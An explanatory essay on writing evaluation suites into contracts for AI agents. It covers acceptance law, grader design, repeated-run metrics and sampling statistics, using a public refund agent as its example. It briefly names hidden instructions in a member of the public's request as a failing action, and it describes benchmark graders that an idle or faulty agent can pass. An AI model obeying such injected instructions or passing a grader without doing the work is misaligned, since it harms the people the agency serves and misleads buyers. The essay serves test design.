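# Evaluation suites as acceptance criteria in contracts for AI agents

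## Acceptance in software contracts

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to complete a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as looking up records and issuing refunds. Companies and public bodies buy agents from vendors under contract, much as they buy other software, and they need to find out whether the product works before they pay for it. Software contracts usually address this by describing a test. After the vendor delivers the product, someone runs the test, and the buyer pays if the product passes.

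For an agent, the test is an evaluation suite: a set of test cases, the environment they run in, the graders that score them and the rule that turns the scores into a result. A grader is a program, AI model or person that decides whether one run succeeded. An acceptance criterion is a condition in the contract that the product must meet before the buyer has to accept it. Acceptance is the buyer's act of taking delivery as conforming to the contract. It usually triggers payment and makes later rejection much harder, so a lot of money can depend on what the suite measures.

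Suppose a public agency buys an agent to handle refund requests from people who have overpaid a fee. The agent reads each request, looks up the payment, applies the agency's refund rules, and issues the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a clerk. The vendor hosts the software on its own servers. Under the contract, the agency must accept the agent if it passes at least 190 of the 200 test cases in the evaluation suite. In one case, a man has paid twice for the same permit. The test environment holds a made-up record of both payments, and after the run the grader checks that the agent refunded one payment, in the right amount, and changed nothing else.

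The agency may refuse the agent if it scores below 190, but otherwise has to take it, even if the officials who watched the test were unhappy.

### From delivery to payment

American law has two main sets of rules on acceptance. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute, covers sales of goods in every state except Louisiana. Federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Acceptance follows much the same sequence under both.

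The vendor first tenders the product, meaning it hands it over as finished. The buyer can then inspect it, which for the refund agent means running the 200 cases, before accepting or rejecting it.

Under UCC section 2-601, a buyer of goods may reject a delivery that departs from the contract in any respect. The common law, which covers services, is more forgiving. *Installation Failure* (Gottlieb, 2015) contrasts the two rules using *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, a 1921 New York case in which a builder had installed the wrong brand of pipe. The pipe was as good as the brand in the contract, and the court did not hold the builder liable. If a contract calls for a score of 190 and the agent scores 189, the common-law rule would help the vendor, which could argue that the two scores are equally good for any practical purpose. The buyer can guard against this when drafting the contract, because the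 court in *Jacob & Youngs* left parties free to make exact performance a condition of payment if they do so in clear words. The vendor has much less room to argue if the contract makes 190 a condition of acceptance rather than merely a target.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-606*, which uses the UCC's standard wording, lists three ways a buyer can accept goods. The buyer can tell the seller that the goods conform, or that it will keep them even if they don't. It can also accept without deciding to, either by failing to reject the goods after a reasonable opportunity to inspect them or by doing something inconsistent with the seller's ownership.

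Under section 2-607, a buyer that has accepted the goods owes the contract price and can no longer reject them. It can still claim damages for a defect, but it loses every remedy unless it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it. The buyer also now has the burden of proving that the goods did not conform to the contract.

The federal rules are similar. The Department of Energy's *Part 46* (2025), which reproduces the rewritten federal rules on quality assurance, defines acceptance as the act by which an authorized official takes ownership of supplies or approves services as performance of the contract. By accepting them, the official acknowledges that they conform. The standard commercial clause in the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026) entitles the contractor to payment for items that the government has accepted.

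### Whether a hosted agent is a "good"

The UCC rules above depend on the agent being a "good", which the Code defines as something movable. The refund agent may not qualify, because it runs on the vendor's servers and the agency never receives a copy.

Martin (2025) explains in *Sales 2024 Cases* that when a deal mixes goods and services, courts often ask which predominates. Under this test, Article 2 applies only if goods predominate. Gottlieb found that courts routinely apply the test to software, and that no Supreme Court ruling has settled the matter. The question is even harder for hosted software. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin had to address it in a dispute between Marquette University and the software company Kuali over an alleged bug in Kuali Research Cloud.

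The 2022 amendments to the UCC help only a little. They add rules for a "hybrid transaction", which the Washington State Legislature describes as a single deal combining a sale of goods with services, a lease of other goods, or a license of other property. New York's version took effect on June 3, 2026, and Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025) counts 32 other states and the District of Columbia that had already adopted the amendments. But a hybrid transaction must include a sale of goods, and an agency that buys only access to a hosted agent probably has no such sale.

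A buyer of an AI agent should not count on the UCC to fill gaps in the contract. If the contract doesn't say how long the buyer has to run the evaluation suite, or what happens after a failure, a court might apply Article 2's rules by analogy or might apply the looser common-law standard. It is much safer to specify both in the contract.

### Going back on acceptance

Under the UCC, a buyer can revoke acceptance only if the defect substantially impairs the product's value to that buyer. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-608* also requires that the buyer either knew of the defect and reasonably assumed the seller would fix it, which the seller then failed to do, or missed the defect because it was hard to discover or because the seller gave assurances. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-608*, the buyer must notify the seller and must act within a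 reasonable time, before the goods change substantially for reasons other than their own defects. A buyer who meets these requirements is in the same position as if it had rejected the goods at the start.

Before acceptance, the buyer can reject the software for any shortfall. To revoke acceptance later, the buyer must show a serious defect and a good reason for having accepted the software.

The traditional federal clause for fixed-price supplies, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price*, is stricter. It makes acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or where the contract provides otherwise. A latent defect is one that exists at acceptance but would not be revealed by a reasonable inspection. A gross mistake amounting to fraud is an error so serious that the law treats it like fraud even though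 nobody intended to deceive. False test results can count as either fraud or a gross mistake amounting to fraud. An older law article, *The Magic Keys*, adds the government's warranty rights as a fourth exception to the finality of acceptance.

The government began rewriting the entire FAR in 2025, which could affect these rules. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* describes a first phase, in which interim "model deviation" texts replaced each part, and a second phase of formal rulemaking. The White House budget office announced the first of three batches of proposed rules in June (OMB 2026). A second followed on September 18 and a third was still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). The September batch included the rules on buying commercial products (Part 12), but neither of the first two batches included the quality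 rules (Part 46).

The finality clause has the same wording in the codified regulation as of March 2026 and in the interim text, and it still carries the date August 1996.

The refund agent, though, would probably not come under that clause. If the vendor sells roughly the same agent to many customers, the agent is a commercial product or service, and the clause for those is more favorable to the buyer. The interim text that the Department of Energy published does not make acceptance conclusive. The government has rights after acceptance if it uses them within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have, and before the item changes substantially for a reason other than the defect. That is close to the UCC's time limit for revocation. Wiley warns that the proposed rules sometimes go further than the interim texts, so this wording may still change.

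Under both clauses, much depends on what the buyer should have noticed, so an evaluation suite can work against the agency that relied on it. Suppose that a month after acceptance, the agent mishandles refunds to closed bank accounts, and none of the suite's 200 cases involved a closed account. The agency calls this a latent defect. The vendor replies that a reasonable inspection would have caught the problem, because anyone able to write 200 cases could have included a closed account. Both arguments are plausible, and the outcome depends on what a court thinks a reasonable inspection of an agent involves, which the standard clauses do not settle.

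### How buyers test software in practice

Large software purchases often go through several acceptance tests. In a factory acceptance test, the vendor shows the product working on its own premises or systems before delivery. A site acceptance test repeats this on the buyer's installation, with the buyer's network and connections to other software. In user acceptance testing, the people who will use the product try to do their ordinary work with it. For the refund agent, the factory test would be a run on the vendor's servers with made-up records, the site test would be a run connected to a copy of the agency's payment system, and the user test would be a week in which refund clerks give it old requests and check what it does.

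Federal rules similarly distinguish testing "at source" from testing "at destination". The Department of Energy's interim Part 46 calls for testing at source where, for instance, the special instruments are there or shipping a bad product would cause considerable loss. It calls for testing at destination where the necessary equipment is only there or the contractor performs the service there. Hosted software mostly removes the concern about shipping losses, but the location of equipment still matters. If only the agency has a realistic copy of its payment system, the test that matters has to run at the agency.

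For commercial services, the same rules require the government to rely on the contractor for all the testing needed before tender. The government keeps the right to test what the contractor tenders, and Part 46 also covers specialized tests that only the government performs, such as "simulated service tests." An evaluation suite for an agent is more or less a simulated service test. The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation also directed contracting officers to add their own inspection procedures when a commercial purchase was complex or served a critical application. The interim Part 12 has no such instruction in its section on quality requirements, so the idea of adding a 200-case test may have to come from the agency itself.

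Contracts usually sort defects by severity. Private software contracts tend to number the classes, with severity 1 for a system nobody can use, and a typical criterion allows no defects in the top two classes and a few lesser ones. Part 46 has three classes. A critical nonconformance is likely to endanger people or to stop a vital agency mission. A major one is likely to make the product fail or to reduce its usefulness materially, and a minor one is not. The contracting officer ordinarily must reject for critical or major problems that the contractor cannot correct in time, while the office administering the contract can usually decide on minor ones. A score of 190 out of 200 doesn't reflect severity, so an agent that writes ten clumsy letters gets the same score as one that sends ten payments to the wrong person.

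A failed test rarely ends the deal. Most contracts give the vendor a cure period, often a few weeks, to fix the product and present it again, and many let the buyer terminate after two or three failed rounds. Repeated attempts also change the odds that a mediocre agent passes. Federal contracting officers ordinarily must give the contractor a chance to correct the product at no extra cost to the government, if the delivery schedule allows. Under the inspection clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the agency can charge the contractor for the retest, and the contractor must disclose the earlier rejection when presenting the product again. Under Part 46 of the regulation, an agency can also accept a product conditionally, set a date for the repairs and withhold enough money to cover them.

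Buyers can accept a product without meaning to, because many vendors' contracts contain deemed acceptance clauses. These treat the product as accepted if the buyer does not send a written rejection within a fixed number of days, or if it starts using the product for real work. The clauses build on the second and third routes to acceptance in UCC section 2-606. Vendors have a fair reason for wanting them, since otherwise a buyer could run its business on the software indefinitely without paying. But an agency with a backlog of 6,000 refund requests and an agent that seems to be working might switch it on for the easy cases while the evaluation suite is still running. Under such a clause, the agency would then have accepted the agent regardless of its score. The simplest fix is a sentence in the contract stating that neither silence nor trial use counts as acceptance.

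Under the inspection clause in federal contracts, a contractor remains responsible for nonconforming supplies even if the government fails to inspect them. Part 46 still requires officers to send rejection notices promptly, because a court may otherwise find that the government accepted by implication. The buyer may also have to prove later that the notice was adequate. In *Amenity Analytics, Inc. v. Magnifi, LLC*, a New York Supreme Court case, the parties disputed whether the buyer had given adequate notice that the software did not function.

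### Kingsway Hall Hotel v Red Sky

An English case from 2010 shows the consequences of a contract with no usable test. In 2006 the Kingsway Hall Hotel in London paid £49,999, plus £7,528 a year in license fees, for a package covering bookings, check-in and sales, according to Construction Management's *Computer calamity*. The hotel chose the package, Entirety, on the recommendation of its vendor, Red Sky. The Register's *Software liability ruling* (2010) reported that the hotel had to hire extra staff to cope with the software's shortcomings, and that it eventually dropped Entirety, looked for another supplier and sued.

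The case note *Kingsway Hall Hotel Ltd v Red Sky IT (Hounslow) Ltd* summarizes Red Sky's defence that the hotel had relied on its own inspection of a standard package and had never made known any special use for it. Red Sky's standard terms excluded every promise about quality and fitness except that the programs would in all material respects do what the "Operating Documents" described. They also capped damages for direct loss at a figure the parties agreed was £70,463.

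Red Sky had not supplied any Operating Documents before the hotel signed. According to extracts from the judgment published by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, Judge Toulmin held that the one written promise, and the exclusions attached to it, did not apply without the documents. The limits on liability were in any case unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act. The software therefore had to meet the terms that English statutes imply into a sale, which required it to be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose. The judge took the purpose to be raising revenue and occupancy, speeding up check-in and check-out, and handling group bookings accurately. Entirety failed both requirements. The hotel could reject it, even after giving Red Sky every opportunity to fix it. Damages came to more than £110,000.

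The hotel won, but the case ended more than three years after it signed the contract, and a judge had to work out what the software was for. An agreed test that included group bookings would probably have made the dispute much shorter. But if Entirety had passed an agreed test that left out group bookings, Red Sky would have had a far better defence.

### Award, warranty and service level

People often confuse acceptance with three related parts of a purchase, partly because the same test scores can appear in all of them.

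An agency chooses among bidders before there is a contract to perform. Under the interim Part 12, it compares offers mainly on technical capability, price and past performance, and awards the contract to the most advantageous one. The agency could run its 200 cases on four competing agents and pick the one that scored 181 because the others did worse or cost three times as much. That choice does not commit the agency to accepting a delivered agent that scores 181.

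A warranty continues to protect the buyer after acceptance. Part 46 describes it as a right to have defects corrected, for a stated period or until a stated event, regardless of what the contract provides about acceptance. Warranties and acceptance are partly substitutes, and under the same rules a contractor may charge less for a warranty if the government reduces its own inspections in return. The warranty usually covers only faulty workmanship and departures from the specification if the government dictates the product's design and tests, but it also covers the usefulness of the design if the contractor is responsible for it. An agency that tells the vendor which model to use and how to write the agent's instructions may therefore be giving up coverage of the design, the more valuable part of the warranty.

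A service level measures performance in use, month after month. The refund contract might require the agent to resolve 95% of real requests correctly each month, with a credit against the fee when it falls short. This differs from passing 190 out of 200 test cases because somebody picked those cases in advance, whereas the monthly figure depends on whatever the public sends in, including requests involving closed bank accounts. Someone also has to keep checking a sample of real refunds to measure it. For services that agencies order from the government's pre-negotiated supply schedules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation already has the agency inspect under a surveillance plan written into the order. The usual remedy for a bad month is a credit, whereas the agency can reject an agent that fails its acceptance test.

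## What counts as a pass for an agent

A pass mark of 190 out of 200 means little unless the contract also defines what it takes to pass one case. For most software, a script of inputs and expected outputs can define this, but that doesn't work well for an agent.

An agent that handles a request correctly once can get the same request wrong the next time. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, points out that a language model's output varies between runs even at its least random setting, because computers round numbers differently depending on the order of the additions and on how they batch requests.

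Agents can also take different routes to the same result. In the case of the man who paid twice for a permit, the agent might read the refund rules or look up the payments first, and it might refund either of the two identical payments. A script that checks for one exact sequence would fail good work. Song advises grading the order of steps only where the contract requires an order, for instance where the agent must verify someone's identity before opening their record.

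An agent can produce the correct result and still do something it should never have done. Suppose it gets a customer his money back, but along the way opens the records of three other people with the same surname. A grader that checks only the customer's balance would pass the run.

### Fixing the test conditions

The contract has to identify the whole system under test, not just the AI model, because the same model can do much better inside one piece of surrounding software than inside another. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models consistently scored higher on a coding benchmark in the Codex CLI setup than in the more basic Terminus-2 setup, by margins from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. The refund agency allows only ten failures in 200, so a difference like that could easily decide whether the agent passes. Song recommends a "release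 manifest", which lists the exact versions of the model, instructions, tool definitions and grading rules in a release, and a buyer could attach one to the contract.

Each run also has to start from the same records. If an earlier run has already refunded the permit, the right action in the next run is to do nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend clearing out anything left from the previous task and freezing the environment. They found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, which lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. The made-up records should also have the same gaps and contradictions as the real ones, or the test will be easier than the job.

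The contract should list the tools the agent may use and specify what happens when one is down. Zhu and colleagues suggest stopping the evaluation in that case, which seems fairer to the vendor than counting a failure.

Time and cost limits matter because an agent can often raise its score by making more attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of very long programming tasks that gives an agent up to 20 hours per task. That may be reasonable for rebuilding a large program, but not for processing an $85 refund. The limits in the test should match those the agency will impose in use.

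Finally, the contract should specify the grader, including the version of any AI model that does the grading, and list the actions that fail a run whatever its outcome. For the refund agent, these would include paying the wrong account, revealing someone else's details and following instructions that a member of the public has hidden in a request.

### A refund case as a behavior contract

Song offers a convenient form for writing all this down. The "behavior contract" adapts design by contract, a method in which programmers state what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. It is a technical specification, but a buyer can make it part of the legal agreement. It has five parts, written b = (C, I, A, V, G). The double-payment case might look like this:

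| Part | What it fixes | The double-payment case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C: context and preconditions | The caller's authority, the state of the records and the evidence the agent needs | The man has signed in. The records show two $85 payments for one permit from the same card, and no earlier refund. The agent must consult the payment record, the permit record and the current refund rules. |
| I: input | The request that starts the run | "I think you charged me twice for my permit. Can I have one payment back?" |
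| A: acceptable outcomes | A set of results, any of which will do | One $85 refund to the original card, against either payment, and a letter giving the amount and the reason. Passing the case to a clerk fails, because the agent has all the evidence it needs. |
| V: verdict | How to grade the run as pass, fail or indeterminate | A program compares the records before and after and reads the log of the agent's actions. An AI model checks that the letter is accurate and clear. Both checks must pass. |
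| G: operating envelope | Limits on time, cost and tool use, and absolute prohibitions | Five minutes, 20 tool calls and 50 cents. The run fails if the agent opens another person's record, pays any other account or changes anything else. |

"Indeterminate" means the grader could not reach a conclusion. Song counts such a verdict as a failure under safety rules and under rules about when the agent must hold back. It leaves the verdict out of the total under rules about quality and reports it separately. Leaving verdicts out would make the pass mark in the refund contract unclear. If the grader can't decide six cases, the agent might need 190 out of 194 or some smaller number, and the parties should settle which before the test.

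Song also distinguishes a search that finds nothing from a search that fails. In a small demonstration, a program had to find 600 kilowatts of capacity across two data centers. One had 400 kilowatts and the other had no record. A version using a common coding shortcut treated the missing record as zero and reported a 200-kilowatt shortage. A version written to the behavior contract reported that it had insufficient evidence and named the site with the missing record. When the record did show zero, both versions correctly reported the shortage.

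A refund agent could make the same mistake by telling the man he never paid twice when the payment system had timed out. So the double-payment case needs a second version, in which the man makes the same request while the payment system is down. The agent passes only if it refers the request to a clerk and names the record it couldn't get. In Song's example of such a scenario, a simulated customer then presses the agent to guess anyway.

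There is little evidence that this method produces better agents. The data center program involves no AI model, and Song's other case study uses invented numbers. But a buyer can use the form without accepting the whole method.

### One run or several

Suppose the agent has a chance p of passing a particular case on one run, and the runs are independent. There are three ways to express its success:

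- Success on one run: p
- Success in at least one of k runs: pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- Success in all k runs: pass^k = p^k

For a whole suite, the tester runs every case k times. The suite's pass^k is the share of cases in which all k runs passed, and its pass@k is the share in which at least one did. Song credits pass^k to τ-bench, a benchmark that includes airline and retail customer service. The two measures diverge quickly:

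| Success on one run | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 16.8% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 66.3% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92.3% |

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every case will pass all eight runs of a case only about 66% of the time. Pass@8 counts a case as passed if at least one of eight runs succeeds, so even an agent that fails half the time would score over 99%.

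Pass@k makes sense when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as when a programmer asks for eight versions of a fix and tests them all. The refund agent works unattended, so if it sends money to the wrong account, nobody is there to choose a better attempt.

Pass^k matters to the agency even though each member of the public makes a request only once, because it roughly measures how much of the work the agency can stop checking. Two agents with a single-run rate of 95% would each make about 300 errors in a backlog of 6,000 requests. One might fail 5% of the time on every kind of request, which gives it a pass^8 of 66%, and the agency couldn't safely stop checking any of its work. The other might always handle 190 of the 200 kinds correctly and always fail on the other ten, which gives it a pass^8 of 95%. The agency could then send those ten kinds to clerks and stop checking the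 rest.

Song proposes running each case three to five times and requiring a pass^k of 100% for rules on safety, authority and missing evidence, and about 95% for ordinary cases. If all cases are equally hard, a pass^5 of 95% requires the agent to succeed about 99% of the time on a single run. A vendor that has priced its product for passing 190 of 200 cases on one run each should account for this stricter standard before agreeing to five runs at the same pass mark.

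Even five clean runs are weak evidence that an agent is free of rare, serious failures. If the agent does something forbidden in 1% of runs on a case, five runs will reveal it only about 5% of the time, so the number of cases and runs matters a lot.

Song also sets a separate threshold for each type of scenario, and uses an invented example to show why. A team changes the instructions of an agent that approves product reviews, so that it refers fewer angry reviews to a person. The suite has 200 cases with five runs each. After the change, the number of cases passed rises from 182 to 191, based on the rows of Song's table. (The paper gives the new total as 93.5%, which would be 187.) But the agent now approves three reviews that contain customers' personal data. A buyer using the refund agency's pass mark would have to accept the new version with 191 passes, whereas Song's separate threshold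 for personal data would block the release.

Published scores usually don't measure what pass^k measures. FrontierSWE's headline figure is the mean of five runs per task, though Epoch AI notes that FrontierSWE's site also reports the best and worst of the five. A buyer who wants pass^k will probably have to ask for the individual run results.

### Programs, AI models and people as graders

A program is the best grader for anything that leaves a definite trace in the records. It costs almost nothing to run and normally gives the same answer every time. But it only checks what its author thought of, and it can be too literal, for example by failing a good letter that says "reimbursement" instead of "refund".

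An AI model can judge whether a letter makes sense, but it makes mistakes and may judge the same letter differently on different runs. Zhu and colleagues found that the AI grader in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". They recommend measuring an AI grader's accuracy, its consistency and its agreement with people before relying on it.

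Human graders understand the work best. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had experienced freelancers grade AI agents on 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The freelancers broke each job into 5 to 20 criteria and labeled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, then marked it pass or fail and gave written reasons. This feedback is very useful, but it takes time. Running the refund suite five times would produce up to 1,000 letters, and at ten minutes each, one person would need about 167 hours to grade them. Human graders also disagree. Song recommends having at least two experts label a sample independently, since persistent disagreement usually means the rule itself is ambiguous.

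For the refund agent, a mixture of grading methods is probably best. A program can check the money, the records and the prohibited actions, and an AI model can grade the letters while clerks grade a sample of them to see how often the model is wrong. The contract should also say whose grade counts when the clerks and the model disagree.

### Suites that grade wrongly

Errors in graders and test environments are common, even in benchmarks that leading AI companies use. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten such benchmarks. In seven, an agent could fail a task despite having the relevant ability, or pass without it. Seven had graders that could misjudge the result, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

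In 38% of the tasks in τ-bench's airline section, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The grader counted these tasks as passed if the database stayed the same, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, ahead of a GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. The UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* reports that a patch has since fixed this.

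The refund suite could easily have the same flaw. If 40 of its 200 cases are requests that the agency ought to refuse, and the grader only checks that no money moved, an agent that crashes on all 40 passes them. The grader should also require evidence that the agent looked up the payment and explained the refusal. Before signing, the parties could use the suite to score an agent that does nothing. They could also run a known correct solution, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, to check that every case can be passed.

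Other errors came from tests that were too narrow. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the input values but never the shape of the data, and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimation by 33 points.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines whether the simulated tools in four agent benchmarks do what their descriptions promise. Grading is generally based on the assumption that they do. The researchers turned each description into checkable statements about what must be true before a call and what the call should change. For three of the benchmarks, a program called each tool in a fresh environment and compared the records before and after. For the fourth, MedAgentBench, the researchers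 read the code by hand. Where they could, they also traced which scores depended on the records that a faulty tool should have changed. Across 34 tools, they confirmed seven tool defects and one defect in a grader.

The grader defect was in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated system of patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the system replies that the change went through but leaves the record as it was. The benchmark's paper discloses this shortcut, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader counts the success message as evidence that the change happened. The published success rates for these tasks, which run as high as 71%, therefore measure whether the agent sent a request in the right form.

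In the telecom section of tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a tool for buying extra mobile data is supposed to work only on active phone lines, but that check had been disabled in the code. When researchers auditing the benchmark requested 40 gigabytes for a suspended line, the tool added the data and billed the customer $80. They then constructed 1,120 runs around this defect. The grader gave all of them full marks with the faulty tool and failed all of them once the tool was fixed. However, none of the benchmark's own reference solutions buys data for a suspended line, so the audit doesn't show that the defect changed any published score.

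The results are most complete for AgentDojo, a security benchmark, where they cover all 25 tools that change records. At least five did not work as described. One was supposed to remove a canceled event from the calendar, but the event still appeared in later searches.

The automatic checker detected only 11 of the 51 defects that the researchers planted in real tools, and it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look suspicious. People reading the code found most of the original defects. An agency that wants to know whether its test tools work should have someone read the code rather than rely on a clean report from a checker.

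For the refund agent, the obvious danger is that the test payment system might accept refunds the real one would reject. If it reports success on a refund to a closed bank account, for example, the agent will pass a case that it would fail in use. The grader should check the account ledger rather than the success message, and someone should run the same handful of refunds in the test system and the agency's own to see whether the results match.

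### FrontierCode 2.0

Some work is hard to grade because the people who do it well follow standards they have never written down. In October 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that tries to test for such standards in programming. It grades code on whether a software project's maintainers would merge it into the project. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

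The agent gets a fairly short request and has to work out the rest from the existing code. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion whose failure would make a maintainer refuse the change. Otherwise its score depends on the weighted criteria it meets, including ones on style and readability. Version 2.0 has more blockers than earlier versions and puts more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the agent should find and fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1.

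*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from the first version, whose grading methods the new one largely keeps. The task was to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the code could break if someone later changed the function, so the solution failed a blocker.

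A grader this demanding can also be wrong, so the task authors tested their criteria by writing deliberately lazy or incorrect solutions, which should fail, and valid but unusual ones, which should pass. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition reports that its reviews often found subtle problems in the original changes. An agency that uses its clerks' past decisions as an answer key should expect to find mistakes in them too.

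A buyer can borrow FrontierCode's blockers, with two changes. The agency should write down as many of its clerks' standards as it can, because a vendor whose agent fails on an unwritten standard will object that the contract never mentioned it. The refund contract should also make any payment to the wrong person fail the whole suite. In FrontierCode, a failed blocker only sets that task's score to zero, so a serious error would still count the same as a trivial one toward the pass mark of 190.

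## Number of tests, pass mark and retests

The refund agency's 200 cases are a sample of the requests the agent will face, and a different 200 would probably have produced a different score. A good agent can therefore fail by chance, and a poor one can pass, even if the graders make no mistakes.

Factories dealt with this problem long before software companies did, using what statisticians call acceptance sampling. A buyer of 10,000 bolts can't measure every one, so it measures a sample and accepts the batch if few enough are bad. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a plan by two numbers: the sample size, n, and the largest number of failures the buyer will accept, c. The refund test is a plan with n = 200 and c = 10.

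### What a pass mark of 190 lets through

Suppose someone draws the 200 cases at random from a large pool of realistic requests, and the agent attempts each one once. Let q be the agent's true failure rate, meaning the share of the whole pool that it would get wrong. The agent passes if it has c failures or fewer, and NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the chance of that as a binomial sum:

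P(pass) = Σ (from d = 0 to c) [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × q^d × (1 − q)^(n − d)

For the refund test, the formula gives these results:

| True success rate | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 98% | 99.7% |
| 97% | 96.0% |
| 96% | 82.0% |
| 95% | 58.3% |
| 94% | 34.1% |
| 93% | 16.6% |
| 92% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 0.8% |

A graph of these figures is the test's operating characteristic curve, and the parties can read two risks from it. The vendor's risk, which quality engineers call the producer's risk, is the chance that an agent good enough for the contract fails. The buyer's risk, which they call the consumer's risk, is the chance that an agent not good enough passes.

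To calculate either risk, the parties have to decide what success rate is good enough and what rate is too low. The refund contract gives only one figure, 190 out of 200, which looks like a requirement of 95%. If 95% is used for both, an agent at exactly 95% fails 42% of the time, and an agent just below 95% passes 58% of the time. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, written for a US defense test center, shows that the two risks always add up to 1 when a single success rate serves as both standards. Adding more cases doesn't help. With 2,000 cases and a pass mark of 1,900, an agent at exactly 95% would still pass about 53% of the time.

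An agency that wants strong evidence of a 95% success rate needs a much higher pass mark. On 200 cases, the mark has to be 196 for an agent with a 95% success rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing. At that mark, an agent with a 97% success rate passes only 28% of the time, and a vendor needs an agent at about 99% to be reasonably confident of passing.

### Choosing the number of cases

The better approach is to agree on two success rates and a tolerable risk for each. The agency might consider a 97% success rate good enough and 93% too low. Truett suggests a vendor's risk of 5%, or 10% at most, and a buyer's risk of 10% or less, though 20% is also common in defense testing.

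These choices give two equations, one for each success rate, with n and c as the unknowns. The equations have no direct formula for their solution, but a short program can try each value of c in turn and find the smallest suite that keeps both risks within their limits. The top row of this table is one of Truett's plans, which allows 10% for each risk. The other rows allow 5% for the vendor's risk and 10% for the buyer's.

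| Good enough | Not good enough | Cases | Failures allowed | Pass mark | Vendor's risk | Buyer's risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 80% | 86 | 12 | 74 | 8.6% | 9.9% |
| 97% | 90% | 104 | 6 | 98 | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| 97% | 93% | 252 | 12 | 240 | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| 97% | 95% | 807 | 32 | 775 | 4.9% | 9.9% |

The smaller the gap between the two rates, the more tests are needed. When Truett raises the lower rate from 80% to 85%, the number of tests goes from 86 to 288. An agency that wants to distinguish 97% from 95% needs about 800 tests, and may decide to accept a wider gap.

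The original refund test is reasonable by this standard. If 97% is good enough and 92% is not, the vendor's risk is 4% and the buyer's risk is 7%. However, the agency shouldn't describe a pass as proof that the agent reaches 95%.

The parties should recompute any plan they copy. Truett also lists a plan with 139 tests and 19 allowed failures that is meant to keep both risks at 5%, but the formula gives a vendor's risk of about 6%.

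### Reporting a range instead of a score

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a score. A 95% interval is calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. For a score of 190 out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice, runs from 91% to 97%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that many agent benchmarks report a single run with no interval, so a buyer who wants one may have to calculate it.

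*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, bases its verdict on the interval. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. A score of 190 passes if the required rate is 90% but is inconclusive if the required rate is 95%.

Allowing an inconclusive result is more accurate than forcing every score into a pass or a fail, but the contract must then specify what happens after one. The obvious next step is to run more cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) permits this only if the testers planned the extra sampling beforehand or use a method that stays valid however often they look at the results.

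### Rare, serious failures

The agency would like to know that the agent never pays the wrong person, but a finite test can only put an upper limit on how often it does.

If the agent makes this error in a share q of runs, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − q)^n. At an error rate of 1%, 299 clean runs would happen just under 5% of the time, so after about 300 clean runs the agency can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple version of the rule, in which the upper limit on a complication's rate is about 3/n after n operations without it. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009) covers the calculation for samples with no failures, and a contract can cite it.

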